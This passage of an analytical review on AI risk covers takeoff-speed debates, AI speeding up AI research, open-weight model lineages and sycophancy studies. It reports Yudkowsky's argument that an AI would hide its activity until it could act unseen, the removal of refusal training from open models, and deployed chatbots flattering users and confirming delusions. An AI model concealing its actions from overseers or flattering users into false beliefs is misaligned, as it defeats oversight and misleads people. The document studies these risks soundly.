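Another of Critch's fast stories involves no selection. Two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against any attack, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Competition creates the danger, but there is only one round and nobody copies a successful variant. Critch makes a good case that competition can be deadly at any speed, but a weaker case that selection can.

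### Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff

The best-known argument for gradual progress is Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than world output has ever grown.

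His main argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. The world should therefore change dramatically before the most powerful systems exist. He expected the gap between AI that causes 50 percent annual growth and AI that causes 100 percent growth to last years rather than months.

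He made a similar argument about money and weapons. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world without taking it over, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. A rival could also have used a weaker system to gain a large military advantage first. This step matters most for selection arguments because it implies that nobody gets far enough ahead to end the competition.

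Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a major exception to the historical pattern. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are quite similar although only humans build power stations. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every early AI system as useful as they can.

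### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then debated Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they disagree mostly about whether smooth technological progress produces smooth effects.

Yudkowsky thought a technology often arrives without a similar but weaker version coming first. For example, nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that thresholds can turn a small improvement into a huge change. He compared two nuclear piles, one in which each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation and one in which it produces 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, the first pile would have about 45 after 10,000 generations, and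 the second about 22 billion. He expected AI that improves AI to cross a similar threshold.

He also doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulations would keep AI from building houses or driving cars however capable it was. Growth might stay near 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. An AI system would have reason to wait while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, and to act once it could hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its ability had risen smoothly.

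Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to answer the essay's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In the conversation that followed, Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in the speed of coding well before any catastrophe. At some point AI would double the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). So Christiano was arguing that there would be a visible run-up to very fast progress. He added that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds. The waiting periods of a few weeks or months that Amodei has proposed are probably too short to cause this,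 but a ban of many years might.

Christiano's prediction about coding has held up well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged by May 2026. That does not refute Yudkowsky, who was most confident about what happens after the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the dispute is hard to settle because, even if everything in society changed within one year, people might later find a measure on which progress had been steady all along.

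### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft model estimating the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second kind would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Crossing that gap would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. Davidson expected growth above fivefold, partly because AI would speed up research on chips and algorithms. In his simulations, that feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

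His central estimate was three years. The second column below shows his probabilities if training human-level AI takes about 10³¹ operations, far fewer than the 10³⁶ he expected.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Davidson's main estimate | With a much lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Davidson warned that these numbers were not robust. They are still useful because they show that a smooth takeoff can also be fast. His model has no sudden jumps, but it gives a substantial chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Anyone who concludes from the model that human-level AI is close and easy to train should also expect a faster takeoff.

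He thought AI's effects would spread more slowly than its abilities grew. He guessed that, if developers could align AI, companies would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent. Selection among products and firms could continue for years after laboratories had built human-level AI, unless a laboratory used the far more capable systems that followed to take control.

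### Whether steady scaling changed minds

Doubts about a sudden takeoff predate 2022. The scenario in which a single system takes over was already losing support in the 2020 survey, and Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff were mostly general ones about technology and investment. Language models kept improving after 2022 as developers trained them with more computing power, which seems to support his view.

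Davidson, the clearest example of someone who used scaling trends as evidence, found them compatible with both speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* has since tested how smooth the trends are by comparing four measures with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's index has grown steadily since progress sped up in 2024. A runaway feedback loop would produce continuing acceleration rather than a single change of pace followed by a new straight line, though several accelerating curves fit the data almost as well.

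Gradual progress became a premise of the revived argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues introduced gradual disempowerment by contrasting it with the sudden loss of control in fast-takeoff accounts. He objects that such gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, as if society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a weakness of relying on a slow takeoff, because the extra years that allow more rounds of selection also give voters, unions and regulators more time to respond.

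### The evidence of 2026

The main question now is how much AI speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, but said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by more than 20 researchers, describes a loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. It urges governments to find out how far laboratories have automated research and to develop ways of constraining an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from the same month, accepts that there are signs of AI speeding up AI research, but argues that even full automation may not cause an explosion, because good ideas may become harder to find or some step may be hard to speed up.

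*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) frames the issue as whether the returns to software research are above or below one. These returns, r, are the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and works in proportion to its quality, each doubling of quality doubles the workforce. The next doubling requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 4.2 months, then 3, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.5, the next takes 12 months, then 24, and progress keeps slowing down. This simple version ignores shortages of computing power and the time needed to train each new model, either of which could slow progress.

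In November, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most detailed measurement so far, based on 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If both central estimates are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

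The finding has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Salvaggio notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was worth a lot of money. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested that spending on computing power explains the gains. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain them, but laboratories also spend computing power on things other than training.

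Even so, the report moved opinion towards faster takeoff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that judgement.

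### What a faster takeoff would do to the selection argument

If doubts about a fast takeoff caused the revival, renewed belief in one should weaken selection arguments. That belief seems to be returning. According to the introduction to Naam's sceptical *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), it is widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) thinks METR's report "spooked" many insiders.

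Hardly anyone seems to have drawn this conclusion, though. Planned Obsolescence comes closest by tying a decisive advantage to the speed of takeoff, but it uses the link to explain why people disagree about AI risk in general. Formal models of selection by Mohseni and by Lo and Zhao appeared in the same month as METR's report. Such papers take months to write, so their timing doesn't show that interest in selection is unaffected by faster progress.

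A doubling of pace is far from a fast takeoff. If the leading laboratory works twice as fast, a rival three months behind it trails by what used to be six months of progress, which is uncomfortable but does not end the race. Other laboratories may be speeding up as well. According to therandomarchivist in *2027*, a newsletter whose own tone is openly alarmed, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

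Moderate acceleration could even strengthen selection relative to human correction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that self-improving AI may speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. In the earlier example of the two assistants, developers cut flattery by 0.05 per cycle, just enough to outweigh users' preference for it. If product cycles take half as long but developers still need the same time to find and fix the problem, they cut flattery by only 0.025 per cycle. Average flattery then rises from 0.500 to about 0.511 in the first cycle instead of falling.

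Whether rapid progress leaves one laboratory far ahead depends largely on whether the others can still copy it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A small lead could grow with every model that helps build the next if such details stay secret, but several laboratories could remain in the race, even with very fast progress, if they leak within weeks.

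## Open-weight models and their descendants

If a developer publishes the finished model, rivals can catch up without leaked research. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, change it and pass on the result. The developer can't recall the copies, and any correction reaches only the users who choose to install it.

Releasing a model's weights weakens its developer's control over the transmission term of the Price equation. If half of a flattering assistant's users run downloaded copies and never update them, each correction lowers average flattery by only half as much as it would if every copy were updated.

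Published models often remain available after they are deleted. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a community on the message board 4chan that makes fake nude images of people. Nearly all the sexual image models the community shared were on a single archive, and 63 percent of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. The archive exists to preserve removed models, so this figure doesn't show how often deletion fails in general.

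### How models inherit

Fine-tuning can alter a model's parameters or, with less compute, produce an adapter, a small file of changes that users load alongside the original model. In both cases, whoever does the training chooses the direction of change.

Quantising a model stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, so quantising is close to plain copying. It can still affect which models spread, because many people can run only the compressed version.

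Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. Averaging could weaken selection, which depends on variation between models. If a trait averaged in the same way as the parameters, one round of merging random pairs would halve its variance. But traits need not average, and a merged model might combine one parent's skill with the other's lack of safeguards.

Distillation requires only the parent model's outputs, not its parameters. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples they generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, inherited its parameters from LLaMA and much of its manner of answering from the OpenAI model. Closed models can therefore have descendants too, though a model trained on outputs inherits less than a full copy does.

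*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism and argues that lines of models can meet the Darwinian conditions through fine-tuning, distillation and retraining. It measures fitness by benchmark performance, which is convenient, but a model can score well and still have few users or descendants.

### Family trees of two million models

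Hugging Face is the largest public library of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the 1.86 million models it then held, building family trees from the labels in which uploaders name a model's parent. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, though only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

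To measure resemblance, they compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each set of labels, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely the two sets matched. They included only fine-tuned models, leaving out merges and quantised copies. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as inheritance would predict.

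Sibling models, however, resembled one another more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed 10 of its parent's 100 terms at random, it would differ from its parent in 10 places and from a sibling in nearly 20. If all the children made the same 10 changes, they would be identical to one another but still differ from the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations are fast and directed.

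They then looked at which traits changed between parent and child.

| Trait | Amount of change | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of parent–child pairs | From restrictive or commercial to permissive or "copyleft" (which requires derivatives to stay open) |
| Task | Differs in 23% of pairs | From extracting features of data, through translation and text generation, to classification |
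| Languages | Far fewer listed | Towards English only |
| Documentation | About half as long | Towards automatically generated text |

The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84 percent of the changes between them go in the same direction, and tasks can be ranked so that 95 percent do. Some of the new licences may break the terms of the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, though some uploaders may not read the terms.

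They attribute such trends to "environmental pressures", including a market for English-language products. Although this sounds like selection, comparing parent models with their children measures transmission. English-only models could become common because many people who fine-tune models work in English, even if each such model attracted fewer users than a multilingual one. To detect selection, researchers would also have to compare models with different traits by how many downloads they get or how many descendants they have.

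In the paper, the few models with a DOI (a permanent identifier used in academic citations) had 29 times as many downloads as the rest. Users may therefore be selecting for good documentation even while it gets thinner in transmission from parent to child. But owners may also register a DOI because their model is already popular.

The labels are also a poor guide to safety, because a developer can remove a model's refusals without changing its licence, language or task. Some of the similarity between sibling models could come from tools that fill in labels automatically.

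### The spread since LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the parameters on 4chan, and Meta could no longer decide who used them. Open models were still well behind closed ones. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for a later Meta model to match GPT-4.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek shortened the lag between closed and open models by releasing R1, the first highly capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs. Other Chinese companies followed. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

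Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. The gap also varies by ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, although Anthropic's best model was well ahead of both.

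This short lag helps keep competition going, since a company that leads by a few months cannot be the only one with a given capability for long. The lag would protect less against a singleton if progress sped up, and it could widen if the leading laboratories kept their best models private and open developers had fewer outputs to learn from.

Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), and more than 2 million by the end of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family is the largest source of descendants. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, Fortune (2026) reports.

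The totals depend on what counts as a descendant. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen label. *The ATOM Report* (2026) leaves out compressed re-uploads and models with five or fewer downloads. A strict count is better for studying new variants, but re-uploads matter more for studying how widely an existing variant has spread.

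### Do models without safeguards spread more?

Developers usually train open models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people remove that training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such "uncensored" models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them. Including merges and datasets, the total was 12,360 repositories, well under 1 percent of the site.

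Production of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool released in late 2025 made them much easier to produce. This increase is mostly evidence about transmission, because more people were producing uncensored models. It would have raised their share even if users were indifferent to them.

Uncensored models show some evidence of selection. One producer's 192 models averaged more than nine compressed copies each, about 1,800 in total, while the rest averaged about two. But a different family was the most widely used in applications, appearing in 30 percent of the 1,643 that 10a Labs found. Its main advantage was that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, offered it by default. The number of new applications also began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the surge in uncensored models. Users seem to have favoured whatever was easiest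 to install.

None of this shows whether removing safeguards helps a model spread. One test would be to compare downloads of uncensored models with downloads of their parents. Because a parent also attracts people who want to build on it, a fairer test would use ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same parent, matched for size, format and release date. Nobody seems to have published either comparison. The figure of 2.4 copies is not enough to settle this without the equivalent figure for ordinary models.

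There is demand for models without safeguards. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored model and charges for its use, and other people made 73 versions of it. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. These facts show that people remove safeguards when enough of them want to, which is worrying even if most users prefer the original models.

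### Most descendants go nowhere

Sceptics can point out that a person still decides to make or download nearly every copy, and that most models are rarely downloaded. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face also reports that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

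This inequality in downloads is consistent with selection, which requires some variants to do much better than others, but it doesn't show that any particular trait is being selected. A model may succeed because of a famous name, an early release or a default setting, and automated systems inflate the downloads of small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. One explanation is that developers rarely replace a component that already works.

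The most popular models are also mostly too small to raise fears of catastrophe. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire. The most downloaded model in the 2025 snapshot detects explicit images. Selection arguments about dangerous AI depend on evidence about the far smaller group of capable open models, and total downloads provide little of it.

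The concentration of models in a few families could make the population easier to influence. If Alibaba makes Qwen safer, thousands of later models may inherit the improvement. They may also inherit a flaw that nobody noticed when developers chose Qwen for its size or licence. A platform can still limit which models it distributes. The account behind 11 percent of the compressed uncensored copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although copies elsewhere may survive.

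### Open weights in the selection papers

Open weights can't have started the revival. Specialists had been discussing the argument since 2019, and Hendrycks had written most of his paper before LLaMA leaked. His argument that AI systems inherit traits from earlier ones relied on developers reusing earlier work, which they can do without publishing anything.

Müller and colleagues' abstract lists evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, self-improving learning rules, and agents that deploy themselves, but it doesn't mention open weights. Yet two of their proposals, to control replication and to treat model variants as genetic material, would be hardest to enforce for models that anyone can download.

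Open weights matter more for the replies to the selection argument. Boudry and Friederich were reassured by developers' control over copying, but developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. People still choose which models get copied, and would keep doing so unless models began to copy themselves, but those people now include thousands of strangers with different aims. The sanctions in Mohseni's model would also be difficult to apply, because an AI system running on someone's own computer is hard to monitor and its original developer cannot shut it down.

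## User preference as a selection pressure on chatbots

Most people use a chatbot that a company runs and never download a model or choose its safeguards. They influence the chatbot mainly by liking some answers more than others. Their preferences can have an effect when developers train models on people's ratings of answers, when developers test a new version on some users before releasing it to everyone, and when customers switch to a rival's product.

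Users select among products in a market only when they switch from one chatbot to another. Their ratings change what the next model is like, so ratings belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Choosing which version of a model to release resembles a breeder picking one puppy from a litter. Most of the evidence is about sycophancy, the best-studied trait that people might favour to their own detriment.

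### Ratings in training

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare answers to the same question, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the ones people chose. Often a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices and scores answers in people's place.

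Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of which answers people preferred, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Picking outputs that a preference model rated highly also sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably cause part of the sycophancy.

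Many later papers repeated this explanation, but few checked whether models were already sycophantic before preference training began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have public versions from each stage of training. It ran three tests on each version. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The third measures how far it spares the feelings of people who ask for advice, including people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The table averages the scores over the three models.

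| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares user's feelings | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest late increase came after preference training. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 11.7 points more often after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which nobody rated how pleasant the answers were. Soubki and colleagues also saw a model become more deferential when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

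Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples triggered it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the four datasets with the strongest effect were fine-tuning datasets.

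This is better evidence of when sycophancy appears than the 2023 paper, because it follows the same models through training. But it covers only three models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't show that human raters played no part in the sycophancy. Larger commercial models, already trained on human preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The small models could have picked up earlier raters' preferences through distillation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. They also found that the preferred answers triggered the sycophantic pattern more than the rejected ones in all three model families. Preference training may therefore have favoured flattery but increased it little, because the models already flattered people so often.

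*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different starting point. Across 13 versions of models from five families, it found that models rarely gave in to a user's objection after pre-training alone, but that every version with any later training showed the behavior. The high score after pre-training in the table may partly reflect how hard these models are to test, since they often produce malformed conversations. On either account, a model can learn to give in before anyone trains it on preferences.

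### How much raters like agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human ratings, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In the first set, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The third, Community Alignment, used raters from five countries and was meant to capture diverse values.

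In all three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer a little more often than the less agreeable one. The paid workers chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. People often preferred the more agreeable answer when agreement was warranted. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

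The pressure from ratings depends heavily on whom a developer asks and how. This supports the comparison of developers to breeders, because a company can change its raters or rebalance their data. But the company would have to want to do so, and a website where visitors vote for whatever they like is the closest of the three to an actual market.

Sycophancy can also increase without any preference for it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised undeserved agreement by about 7 points. A company that adds a memory feature to make its chatbot more useful might therefore also make it more sycophantic. In another experiment, they trained a small model against an automated judge that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. It showed about 3 points more undeserved agreement than a model whose judge de-emphasized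 those values. However, they had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased undeserved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Harm that users notice and harm they don't

Ordinary users rate their own conversations, so they have more at stake than paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to flag conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or taking over decisions that ought to express their values.

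Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

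Sycophantic agreement was the most common way conversations threatened to distort users' beliefs. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' claims that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Users often asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it. This looks like demand for a harmful trait, although only a small minority of users want it.

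The researchers also examined user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average.

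This finding about user preference is probably the most important one for the selection argument. Ratings can penalise harm people recognise while rewarding harm they don't, so training on them could make a chatbot's mistakes harder to notice. But the evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may differ from those who don't.

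Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Selection for pleasing but harmful answers would produce this trend, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or in how much they confide. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharp rise, but the increase continued gradually for months. *Who's in Charge?* does not attribute the increase to any single cause.

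The researchers also tested whether a preference model would pass users' tastes on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best from larger and larger groups. If the model favored disempowering replies, as users' ratings suggest users do, the share of such replies among those selected should have risen with group size, but it hardly changed. The developers had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have blocked the pressure from users. But selection by the model didn't reduce disempowering replies either, so any tendency Claude already had toward them would have survived.

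### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval influencing a release is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

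OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and later concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the update did well in the company's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

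User approval therefore favored the model twice, first in training and then in the decision to release it, and it outweighed the testers' doubts. This is stronger evidence than any simulation, since a real company distributed a more harmful variant partly because users liked it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

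OpenAI also corrected the flattery within days. It was so crude that users mocked it online, which made it easy to identify. A version that pleased people in the trial and later gave them slightly worse advice might have stayed in use for months. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with false beliefs they remain happy with.

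Release decisions offer few rounds of selection. Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through only five major updates since its launch about a year earlier. That is too few for a slight preference for flattery to accumulate much, but a strong preference can have a large effect if a single update goes wrong, as in April 2025.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them protested. Some had come to depend on it. This is a small but real example of users deciding which variant survives. But the version they defended was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people missed it for various reasons, including its warmth and its place in their routines. The protests are better evidence of attachment to a particular chatbot than of demand for sycophancy.

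### Would people return to a flattering chatbot?

For sycophancy to spread through the market, customers would have to stay with or switch to more sycophantic products. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

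A selection argument depends on a trait like this, which harms people and also brings them back. But Cheng and colleagues recorded only what participants said they would do. People often say they will return and then don't, and real customers also consider price, speed and which chatbot is already on their phone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave participants something closer to a real choice of chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each worked on 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a sum with a stranger. Before deciding, they said which way they were leaning, and in some tasks they then talked for a few minutes with either a standard chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards they said whether they wanted the same chatbot in a later conversation, and for a random 1 percent this choice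 could take effect.

The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. For the other chatbot, the figure was 77 percent. Participants rated the other chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

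These findings seem to contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, but that study compared a sycophantic model with one that avoided sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared roughly the usual amount with even more. Both results would make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery and find more of it tiresome. The market would then keep sycophancy near its present level rather than push it ever higher, and a developer that removed it altogether might lose customers. The topics also differed, and people may want support after a quarrel but arithmetic when they are estimating their taxes.

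### How much harm sycophancy does

A preference for sycophancy matters less if sycophancy does little damage, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results are reassuring here. Talking to the standard chatbot made people's choices less extreme. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would grow. The chatbot also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost none of this moderating effect, but it didn't make choices significantly more extreme than they were with no chatbot.

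This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions facts the user had overlooked. An adviser that offers only examples that support the user's view is more dangerous. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that such examples can mislead even a perfectly logical person if they take the examples for a fair sample.

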